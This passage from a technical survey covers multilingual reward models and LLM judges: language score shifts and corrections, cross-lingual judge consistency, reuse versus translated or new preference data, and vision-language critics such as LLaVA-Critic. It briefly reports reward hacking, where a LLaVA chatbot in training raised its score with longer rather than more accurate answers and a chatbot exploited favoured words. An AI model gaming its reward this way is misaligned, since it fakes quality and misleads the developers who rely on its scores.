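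Measures that don't use token probabilities support the idea better. URM's five attribute scores differed more from one another in languages that it scored higher (correlation 0.73). The team also sampled five written judgements of each answer from two of the judges, and these varied more in meaning in languages with higher ratings (correlations of 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B).

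Still, uncertainty doesn't account for the whole shift. When the researchers predicted scores from surprise and then added language as a second predictor, the fit improved significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. If uncertainty itself raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher than less surprising ones in the same language. On Chat Hard, they scored higher in all 23 languages with BTRM Qwen but lower in all 23 with URM.

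These tests do not cover the effect of preference training. Reward models learn which answers deserve low scores mostly from English preference pairs, and what they learn may carry over only partly to other languages. That would fit both the low scores for bad English answers and the wider spread of English scores.

### Correcting scores by language

A developer can measure how far each language's average score is from the overall average and subtract the difference from that language's scores. This has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. In the Hindi example, subtracting 0.8 from every score and raising the threshold from 1 to 1.8 both keep the same two answers. For the four scalar models, the correction reduced the average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points.

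Adjusting each language's scores by a single number cannot remove the rest of the gap, because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and some answers gain or lose points in particular languages. Such interactions made up about 19% of the variation that remained after the correction.

The correction also requires averaging scores over the same answers in every language. If a developer averaged scores from ordinary user traffic instead, subtracting those averages would also remove real differences in quality. Per-language thresholds work only if the system identifies the language reliably, which is harder for languages with little data.

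### When the shift matters in training

Whether the shift affects reinforcement learning depends on which answers the algorithm compares. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

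Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If the whole group is in Hindi, a shift of 0.8 raises every reward and the average equally, so the advantages don't change. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences between languages in the spread of rewards.

The shift does not cancel if the chatbot can switch language. Suppose it writes a good and a mediocre answer in English, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and equivalent answers in Hindi, with rewards of 1.8 and 1.4. The group average is 1.2, so training would make the mediocre Hindi answer more likely and the good English answer less likely. Over many rounds, the chatbot could drift towards Hindi regardless of the user's language. Best-of-n selection has the same problem when the candidates are in different languages.

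This argument is inferred from the formula, not from an experiment. The size of the effect would also depend on how much a score changes when only the answer is translated, which the Cambridge team did not measure because they translated each prompt together with its answer. Zhang and colleagues came closer in their study of cultural awareness. They kept each prompt in one language, translated the answer into ten languages, and compared the scores. Consistency varied considerably between reward models and between prompt languages, and the more accurate models were more consistent.

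The language a chatbot answers in can change during training. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that covers English and eight Indian languages, without rewarding it for answering in the user's language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. When the model answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indian scripts, the Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average.

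That result does not confirm the argument about shifted scores. The rewards came mainly from task graders, such as checks on the format of structured data, and the Latin-script answers may have been better in other ways. The drift was also towards English, whereas the Cambridge scores would favour other languages. In a second run, Raj and colleagues added Indian-language tasks and a bonus for using the requested script. Use of the right script on one test still fell from 95.1% to 84.6%, so such a bonus is not a dependable safeguard.

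In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) put answers in several languages in one group so that a chatbot could learn from whichever language produced the best answer. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, not with a trained reward model, but these scores also varied with the pair of languages, even for exact translations. To correct for this, the team estimated each language pair's average score from 30 translations, then subtracted the difference between that average and the overall average from each score. In an alternative version, they replaced each score with its rank among typical scores for that language pair. Answers in the wrong language received no reward.

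With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method averaged 32.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 30.4 for GRPO with answers in one language. With two other models, the advantage was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. These comparisons test the whole method, so they do not isolate the effect of correcting the scores.

### Do judges agree with themselves across languages?

Even if a judge's average score is the same in every language, it could accept an answer in German and reject the same answer in Thai. Fu and Liu tested five judges on 25 languages and five tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. Each judge saw one answer at a time and gave either a correct/incorrect verdict or a rating from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater.

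Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their full results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for ratings. Kappa is hard to interpret here because every answer was a correct reference answer. A perfect judge would always say "correct", and when nearly all verdicts are the same, two languages agree very often by chance. The last column below gives the share of cases in which two languages received the same verdict, calculated from kappa.

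| Judge and task | Answers judged correct | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa of the three but changes its verdict least often. Llama's result is poor by either measure, since random yes-or-no verdicts would agree about half the time. The study is good evidence that some judges are inconsistent on some tasks, but its average kappa makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

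Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its ratings raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on question answering and by a smaller amount on translation. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports similar values for another judge, from 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets. It also notes that consistent ratings can still be wrong.

Direct scores may also match human opinion less well than pairwise choices do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which the average kappa between people and judges was 0.49 for pairwise choices but 0.31 for direct scores, with particularly low agreement in Bengali and Odia.

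Pairwise verdicts change with language too. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, translated 419 answer pairs into Chinese and gave both versions to four recent judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges changed their verdicts in 11% to 14% of cases, and all four were most accurate in English. Yin also asked them to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose Chinese more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the Chinese version 15.0% of the time and the English one 2.6%.

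Zhou and colleagues found a preference for English instead. They had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an exam question, one in English and one in another language, with no ties allowed. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B nearly always favoured the question's language. M-Prometheus also tended to prefer text that was more predictable to it, whereas the Cambridge study linked high scores to less predictable text. The direction of the preference seems to depend on the judge, the languages and the form of the comparison, so developers need to measure it for their own set-up.

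## Is it better to reuse an English reward model, translate preferences or collect new ones?

Reusing an English reward model is usually the best place to start. In published comparisons, it does about as well as a reward model trained on translated preferences, and often better. One English model can also serve many languages. Judges trained on newly built multilingual data score about 1 to 5 points higher on multilingual benchmarks than judges trained on English data alone, but their training sets were also larger. Few of these comparisons include low-resource languages, and the most accurate reward model does not always produce the best chatbot.

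### Reusing a reward model across languages

A developer who wants to improve a Turkish chatbot needs Turkish prompts and a reward model that can score Turkish answers. That reward model could still be trained on English preferences, provided that its underlying language model had already learned both languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested reusing reward models across languages on two tasks. For summarisation, they had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained one reward model per language and used each to improve a summariser in every language, which gave 30 pairings where the reward model and summariser were in different languages. For dialogue, they used human preferences in English, Spanish and Russian. They improved the summarisers by both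 reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, but used only best-of-n for the dialogue models because reinforcement learning did not work on the dialogue data.

Evaluators then compared the improved model's answers with those of the model it started from, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. People preferred the improved model in up to about 70% of cases for the language pairs they judged. Ratings by two large language models, PaLM 2 and GPT-4, also showed improvements in nearly all combinations.

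These reward models learned from human ratings in each language, so the study compares foreign and native preferences fairly. Training with a reward model from another language sometimes produced a better model than training with one from the target language. English ranked first most often as the source language, but it also had the most data, with about 14,000 rated summaries compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for the other languages. The overall ranking of source languages did not follow the amount of data, but the extra data could still explain some of English's lead.

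Wu and colleagues suggest that a foreign reward model can sometimes do better because its biases are harder to exploit. A Spanish reward model may learn to reward particular Spanish words that happened to be common in highly rated answers, and a Spanish chatbot can then raise its score by using those words more. An English reward model has its own biases, but they concern English words, which a Spanish chatbot rarely writes. To test this idea, the team tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to be strong support.

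The same study compared reuse with translation, which meant running each language's ratings through Google Translate and training a new reward model on the result. With best-of-n selection and PaLM 2 as the evaluator, reuse had an average win rate of 58.8% and translation 57.5%. The two are nearly equal in quality, but reuse needs only one reward model for all target languages, while translation needs one for each.

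Reusing an English reward model still requires text in the target language. Before preference training, Wu and colleagues trained each model on example answers in the target language. When they replaced those examples with translated ones, summaries became much worse, partly because the translated examples came from sources with a different style. All six languages were relatively high-resource, so the results may not hold for a language such as Swahili.

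### English preferences against translated ones

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) went further and called English a lingua franca for reward modelling. They collected about 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA, an open translation model. They then trained scalar reward models that differed only in the language of these pairs and tested the models on translated versions of RewardBench.

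The target-language models therefore learned from machine translations of the English data, not from the preferences of Spanish or Korean speakers. The experiment compares the original English data with a translated copy, so it cannot show whether reuse is better than collecting new preferences.

The next table compares the two kinds of reward model. The paper's main text covers the 3-billion-parameter models, and its appendix adds the larger one.

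| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Qwen2.5 3B, translated | Qwen2.5 3B, English | Qwen2.5 7B, translated | Qwen2.5 7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
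| Average | 70.2% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 75.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

English training data gave a 4.8-point advantage with the small Llama model and 3.2 points with the small Qwen model, but only 0.4 with the larger Qwen model. If the advantage keeps shrinking as models get larger, the choice of training data would hardly matter for accuracy at the sizes developers now use, but three models are not enough to be sure.

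Most of English training's advantage with the 3B models came from Reasoning pairs, where it was ahead by almost 12 points on average. On the other three categories together, it was ahead by about 1.5. On Chinese Chat pairs it was behind, by 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen, and the English-trained models scored only 55% and 59%, not far above guessing. This failure isn't visible in the averages, but it would matter a great deal to someone building a Chinese chatbot.

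The appendix also shows how each model did on languages other than the one it was trained on. On Korean pairs, the small models trained on Spanish or Italian translations beat those trained on Korean translations. The same happened on Chinese pairs. Among the 7B models, the one trained on Spanish translations had the best average across the four languages, at 77.0%, a point above the one trained on English. So matching the training language to the test language seems to matter less than the quality of the training text or how well the underlying model knows the training language.

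Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train chatbots. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO. In three languages, GPT-4o judged the chatbots trained with the English reward model to be better than those trained with one trained on translated data, and in Chinese it rated them about equal.

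### The explanation from internal representations

Hong and colleagues explain their result by how much preference training changes the hidden states of the underlying model. They took passages that exist in five languages and recorded the hidden state that each reward model produced at the end of each version. Five hidden states form a matrix with five rows. From this matrix they computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each of five independent directions, and then the share of the largest:

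f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅).

The value of f is 1 if all five hidden states point the same way and 0.2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. If f rises during preference training, the model is representing the five versions more similarly.

The English reward models kept f closest to its value in the original model, and the Korean ones raised it most. The rise was larger in Llama, which also lost more accuracy from translated data. Hong and colleagues conclude that English preference training preserves the original model's knowledge of languages and tasks, while training in other languages erases some of it. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 have token embeddings of similar size in all five languages, unlike two models trained mostly on English. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama's and Qwen's original representations are worth preserving.

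The measurements are consistent with the accuracy results but don't establish the cause. Every non-English training set was machine-translated, so awkward text, rather than the language itself, could have caused the larger changes. One could test this by training on English pairs that had been translated into Korean and back. If this damaged English training too, translation would be the cause. It is also unclear why a higher f should be harmful, since a reward model that represents a Korean answer and its English equivalent in the same way might be expected to transfer better.

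### How translation can spoil a preference pair

To train on translated preferences, a developer runs the prompt and both answers from an English preference pair through a translation system and copies the English label. Every step can introduce errors, and usually nobody checks whether the chosen answer is still the better one after translation.

| Step | Possible problem | Effect on the pair |
|---|---|---|
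| Selecting English pairs | The prompt asks for help with English spelling | Neither translated answer makes sense |
| Translating the chosen answer | English "you" becomes the informal "du" in a German letter to a judge | The better answer gains a serious fault |
| Translating the rejected answer | The system silently corrects bad grammar | The fault that decided the label disappears |
| Copying the label | Readers in the new language want a more indirect refusal | The label is wrong even if the translation is perfect |

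A moderate number of random errors does limited harm. Suppose raters prefer the chosen answer with probability p, and translation reverses a share e of the labels at random. The reward model then learns from labels that favour the better answer with probability

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, p′ is 0.82. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to log(0.82/0.18) = 1.5. As long as e is below one half, the model still ranks the better answer first, but with less confidence.

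Systematic translation errors are worse because more data would repeat the same bias. For instance, if a translation system makes more mistakes in long answers, and the chosen answers are usually long, the reward model may learn to tolerate or even prefer clumsy text. Translated pairs, like translated benchmarks, also rarely contain answers that slip into another language.

Developers have put up with these problems because translated data is cheap. Okapi, a 2023 project by Viet Lai and colleagues, used automatic translation to build chatbot training data in many languages. According to *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), Okapi provides 42,000 preference comparisons for each language, along with 52,000 example answers and 64,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), by John Dang and colleagues, studied preference training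 in 23 languages. It compared DPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method that measures each answer's reward against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

### Translated against newly generated data

A developer can also have a strong language model write new prompts and answers in each language. This avoids translation, but no human supplies the preferences. *M-Prometheus* is a family of open critics built this way, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

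Its creators started from about 1,000 scoring rubrics written for the English critic Prometheus. For each rubric, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five prompts in each of French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For each prompt, it wrote five answers meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5, with an explanation in English. The team made preference pairs by matching the answer meant to score 5 with each of the other four, and the answer meant to score 4 with the one meant to score 2. They assumed that answers written to deserve higher scores really were better. They also generated 80,000 scored translations covering eight language pairs.

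To see which data helped, the team trained several versions of a critic from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first used only the English Prometheus data, and the others added other data to it. Each critic then picked the best of 30 answers by a small chatbot in French, Chinese and Hindi. The last column shows the win rate of those picks against the chatbot's ordinary answers.

| Added training data | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Best-of-30 win rate |
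|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English only) | 77.7% | 78.2% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Translated, 3 languages | 77.7% | 78.2% | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| Newly generated, 3 languages | 78.6% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Newly generated, 5 languages | 78.8% | 77.6% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| Scored translations | 77.8% | 78.0% | 67.5% | 59.7% |

The team concludes that new data beats translated data. With three languages each, new data scores higher in every column except M-RewardBench, which is itself a translated benchmark. Compared with English-only training, however, new data in three languages raised MM-Eval by only 0.2 points and lowered M-RewardBench by 1.3, so reusing the English data would have worked just as well on these two benchmarks. New data did help in best-of-30 selection, but translated data also helped there, by 5 points.

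The two datasets differ in more than translation. GPT-4 wrote the English data that the team translated, whereas Claude wrote the new data, so the new answers may be better examples. Each row of the table also comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The full M-Prometheus models show how much such results depend on the test set-up. *M-Prometheus* reports that the 14B version scored 77.3% on MM-Eval, compared with 68.2% for the Qwen2.5 model it started from. But *mR3*, which used its own instructions for the judge, reports 78.0% for the same untuned Qwen2.5 model. Better instructions may have raised the score as much as the additional training did.

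### Human preferences in 13 languages

Collecting new preferences from speakers of each language is the most direct option and the most expensive. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which NVIDIA released in 2025, contains 40,476 comparisons, 8,063 of them in languages other than English. The prompts came from conversations users had shared online, and 17 language models wrote the answers. Three to five annotators, who had to be fluent in the language, rated each pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. It told annotators to mark down any answer in the wrong language, so the data cover a fault that translated pairs almost never contain.

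The languages are mostly high-resource. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. Indonesian makes up 2.1%, or about 170 comparisons.

NVIDIA trained separate 70-billion-parameter scalar reward models on the English and multilingual parts of the data. On RM-Bench, which includes pairs with small factual errors, the multilingual model scored 82.4% and the English one 79.9%. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, logic, maths and code, the English model scored 73.7% and the multilingual one 69.4%. A model trained on all the data scored lower than the better of the two on each test. NVIDIA attributes this to different style preferences, since the English-trained model favours long answers more. Both tests are in English, so the results provide little evidence about other languages.

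*mR3* later tested two 49-billion-parameter judges built on this collection, one English and one multilingual. The multilingual judge scored 0.8 points higher on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, but 1.2 points lower on IndoPref. The training sets also differed in size and in the tasks they covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. It is still the closest available comparison between human preferences in English and in several languages.

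That is a disappointing result from thousands of expert judgements. One possible reason is that M-RewardBench takes its labels from English, so it can't measure whether a judge has learned what Korean readers prefer. A fair test of collected preferences would need new human labels in the same languages. The published results for these two judges include such a test only for Indonesian, which had the least training data.

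### mR3 and the choice of reasoning language

*mR3* covers far more languages (125) by combining over 3 million examples from existing sources. These include HelpSteer3-Preference, human votes from Chatbot Arena, and multilingual questions about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Many of these questions have a known correct answer, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. GPT-4.1 wrote scoring rubrics for the datasets that had none.

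The open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B then judged each example three times, once with instructions and reasoning in English, once with instructions in the example's language and reasoning in English, and once with both in the example's language. The team kept only the examples that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly all three times, then removed as too easy those that a smaller model got right in all five tries. From the remaining 441,000, they selected 100,000 examples in 72 languages and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts, starting with the easiest of them.

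R3, an earlier family of judge models by some of the same researchers, was trained with a similar method but only on English data. Its results show how well English training transfers to other languages when the underlying models are the same.

| Judge | RewardBench | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 88.0% | 84.5% | 80.1% | 68.8% |
| R3 4B, English data | 87.5% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
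| mR3 4B, multilingual data | 89.7% | 87.6% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3 14B, English data | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3 14B, multilingual data | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |

English training barely changed either model's scores on M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. Multilingual training helped on all three non-English tests, especially for the smaller model. On M-RewardBench, it added 3.1 points to the 4B model and 0.7 to the 14B model. The R3 models in the table learned from 4,000 or 14,000 examples, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference between English and multilingual training. Even so, this is the best evidence that multilingual training data improves a judge that already knows many languages.

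Reasoning in English gave the most accurate verdicts, before and after training. Instructions in the target language made little difference as long as the reasoning stayed in English. Reasoning in the target language was the least accurate but improved the most with training, and ended up more accurate than English reasoning in the untuned models. English reasoning is therefore the safer choice for automatic scoring.

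A reward model may also need to explain its judgments to people who read other languages, such as Thai or Polish. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated such explanations from 1 to 3. When the models reasoned in the rater's own language, mR3 14B averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with about 2.06 and 2.05 for untuned Qwen3-14B. Several raters said they preferred explanations in their own language to English ones.

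### Training multilingual chatbots with an English reward model

Most of these results concern the accuracy of the reward model. In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues studied the chatbots that result from reusing an English reward model. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had two open chatbots, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A scalar reward model trained only on English preferences scored all the answers.

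The team used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. As the rejected one, they used the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, rather than the worst answer. With an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, the target score would be −4. They then trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO. Only the prompts were translated, since the chatbots wrote the answers themselves.

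On a collection of 32 tests of knowledge, reading and grammar, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training method, usually by about a point or less. Aya hardly changed. The paper's text reports gains for Aya in 11 of 14 combinations, but the table shows only 7, none above 0.6 points.

Open-ended answers improved more. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, the trained EuroLLM and Aya models beat the originals in all seven languages, with win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM and 55% to 66% for Aya. With a second judge, Magistral-Small, the gains were smaller, and the original Aya model won in English and Danish. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Evidence on reuse in such low-resource languages is scarce, and these results come from automatic judges whose reliability in Maltese or Welsh nobody has established.

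Training directly on translated example answers, without a reward model, made both chatbots worse in nearly every language, by as much as 11 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that preference pairs tolerate translation errors better because one answer only has to be better than the other. To test whether translating the prompts was worthwhile, they also trained EuroLLM on English pairs alone. Translated prompts did better in four of six languages and on average. Without Italian, however, the average gain was 0.6 points with English pairs and 0.3 with translated ones.

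When the team trained on all languages together, a pair could contain answers in two languages, with the prompt in either, and this choice affected the results.

| Language of the prompt | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the chosen answer | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Random | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.5 | +3.6 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
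| Same as the rejected answer | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −4.7 | +7.3 | −2.8 | −0.9 |

A likely explanation is that pairing a French prompt with a chosen answer in German and a rejected one in French teaches the chatbot not to reply in French. Italian shows the opposite result, which the team attributes to the small number of Italian tests and their high variance.

Score differences between languages can also be a problem when pairs mix languages, but the problem seems to have been minor here. For EuroLLM, the average score differed by at most 0.9 between languages, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. Each language also appeared about as often among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. However, the seven languages were English and six others of the kind that an English-trained reward model handles best, so a mixture that included Hindi or Korean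 might behave differently.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better chatbot?

Developers choose between reuse, translation and collection mainly by comparing pairwise accuracy. In the multilingual studies that also measured the quality of the resulting answers, accuracy predicted that quality poorly. The table shows five judges from the M-Prometheus study, along with their results on the best-of-30 test described above.

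| Judge | Trained to evaluate in | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | Best-of-30 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No special training | 80.8% | 68.2% | 54.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | English | 67.3% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Hercule 7B | Six languages, translated data | 65.1% | 49.2% | 64.9% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | English and five others | 77.5% | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | English and five others | 79.5% | 77.3% | 64.4% |

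Hercule, a critic trained on translated data, did no better than chance on MM-Eval and trailed Qwen2.5-14B by 16 points on one benchmark and 19 on the other. Yet it picked better answers than Qwen2.5-14B in a best-of-30 test, perhaps because the tasks differ. On the benchmarks, a judge chooses the better of two answers, but in the best-of-30 test each judge rated one answer at a time, and the team broke ties at random. A judge without special training may give many of the 30 answers the same rating, which would make the choice among them random.

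Reinforcement learning gives similar results. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.3 70B with RLOO, using either the English or the multilingual reward model from HelpSteer3-Preference. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests in English, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, even though the multilingual one was more accurate on RM-Bench. Each run used prompts from its reward model's own training data, so the second chatbot was trained on prompts in other languages but tested in English. The English reward model also favours long answers, which may have raised its chatbot's score with the GPT-4 judges used in such tests. NVIDIA did not report how either chatbot performed in the other 13 languages.

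*mR3* trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 chatbot with DPO, one using mR3 14B as the reward model and the other using NVIDIA's multilingual 49B judge. The two judges are level on M-RewardBench, and mR3 leads by almost 10 points on MM-Eval. On open-ended requests in 23 languages, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 and to 47.0% with NVIDIA's judge. On regional knowledge in 44 languages and on three maths tests, the version trained with mR3 scored 1.6 to 2.7 points higher than the other. Much of mR3's training data consists of questions with a correct answer, while NVIDIA's consists of human preferences, and each judge produced the better chatbot for tasks that resemble its data.

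Wu and colleagues tested most directly whether more accurate reward models improve the summariser more. For each target language, they ranked the reward models by accuracy and by how much they improved the summariser. The two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.1, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Their Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate on Vietnamese summaries as always guessing the more common rating, yet it improved the English summariser more than any other reward model did in reinforcement learning.

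## How does an open vision-language critic such as LLaVA-Critic work?

LLaVA-Critic is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 113,000 example evaluations. It scores an answer to a question about an image, or chooses between two answers, and gives its reasons. Most of the verdicts and all of the reasons in its training data came from OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so it largely imitates their judgement. Its 2025 successor, LLaVA-Critic-R1, learns from preference labels alone, and this training also made it better at answering questions.

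### LLaVA-RLHF's reward model and its captions

LLaVA is a family of open vision-language models, and LLaVA-RLHF is a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sun, Shen and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons of answers about images for about $3,000 (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). Crowdworkers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims the image does not support) and considered helpfulness only if the answers tied. The team then trained a 13-billion-parameter scalar reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

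In early reinforcement learning runs, this reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. It had started as a fine-tuned LLaVA chatbot and inherited that chatbot's weakness at matching text to images. The chatbot being trained with the reward model learned to score higher by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model facts about the image as text, during both training and scoring. For each photograph from COCO, a public image collection, they added five existing captions. For each question in a set that requires outside knowledge, they added three written explanations of the correct answer.

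Suppose a photograph shows a parked motorcycle and the chatbot says that a woman is riding it. If the captions all describe a parked motorcycle, the reward model can find the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the captions, without recognising anything in the picture. Better scoring with captions is therefore no evidence that a reward model interprets images well. Captions also omit many details, such as small signs and people in the background, and a photograph that a user has just taken has no captions.

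The team also added rewards based on fixed rules. A correct answer to a multiple-choice or yes/no question earned 2 points, and each answer's length changed its reward by

c × (number of tokens / 896).

The constant c was −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 448-token answer therefore lost 5 points on a general question and 20 on a detailed description, but gained 1.25 on a complex reasoning question.

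The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. LLaVA-Bench compares the chatbot's answers with those of a text-only GPT-4. In MMHal-Bench, which focuses on hallucinations, GPT-4 rates answers to 96 questions on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, no added facts | 93.4 | 1.8 |
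| Plus reinforcement learning, with added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

The added facts seem to have helped, although the last row also includes the reward for correct answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions. Hallucinations did not become rarer. They appeared in 67% of the 7B chatbot's answers before reinforcement learning and 68% after it, and in 55% of the 13B chatbot's answers before and 57% after. The average rating rose because MMHal-Bench also gives points for informative answers.

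### Prometheus-Vision and its reference answers

*Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained an open critic that gives reasons for its scores, unlike a scalar reward model. The critic takes five inputs: an image, an instruction, the answer to evaluate, a scoring rubric and a reference answer that deserves full marks. It then writes feedback, followed by a score from 1 to 5.

In one example, the image is a parody of the Mona Lisa with a dachshund's head. The rubric covers whether the answer shows an understanding of the parody and compares it suitably with the original. The critic gives the answer a score of 5, with feedback that it identifies the painting and describes how the dog's fur blends into the clothing.

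Nearly all the training data came from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time. Lee and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4V expanded them to 15,000, covering 5,000 images. GPT-4V then generated 30,000 instructions with reference answers. For each instruction, it also generated five answers, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and feedback on each answer. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the resulting 150,000 examples.

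Nine annotators scored answers to 45 questions, 15 from each of three benchmarks, for comparison with the critic's scores. The 13B critic's scores correlated with theirs at 0.639 on LLaVA-Bench and 0.870 on Perception-Bench, the team's own test set. Both figures are uncertain because each is based on only 15 questions. The paper's introduction swaps the 0.639 figure with the critic's correlation with GPT-4V, which was 0.786.

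A larger test measured agreement with GPT-4V and included a text-only GPT-4 as a judge, which received a caption written by LLaVA-1.5 in place of the image. The last two columns cover tests with short answers.

| Judge | LLaVA-Bench | Perception-Bench | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, untuned | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.346 | 0.409 |
| Prometheus-Vision 13B | 0.786 | 0.832 | 0.393 | 0.512 |
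| GPT-4 with a caption | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.605 | 0.723 |

Fine-tuning clearly made LLaVA-1.5 agree more with GPT-4V. But a judge without the image came close to the fine-tuned model on two of these tests and did much better on the other two. Every judge also had a reference answer, which contains much of the necessary information about the image. These correlations are therefore little evidence of how well Prometheus-Vision checks an answer against the image. The critic was also weaker on charts and diagrams, which were rare in its training data.

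### LLaVA-Critic's training data

LLaVA-Critic appeared in October 2024. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a general evaluator for many kinds of image task. Its training set covers 46,000 images and contains about 73,000 pointwise and 40,000 pairwise examples.

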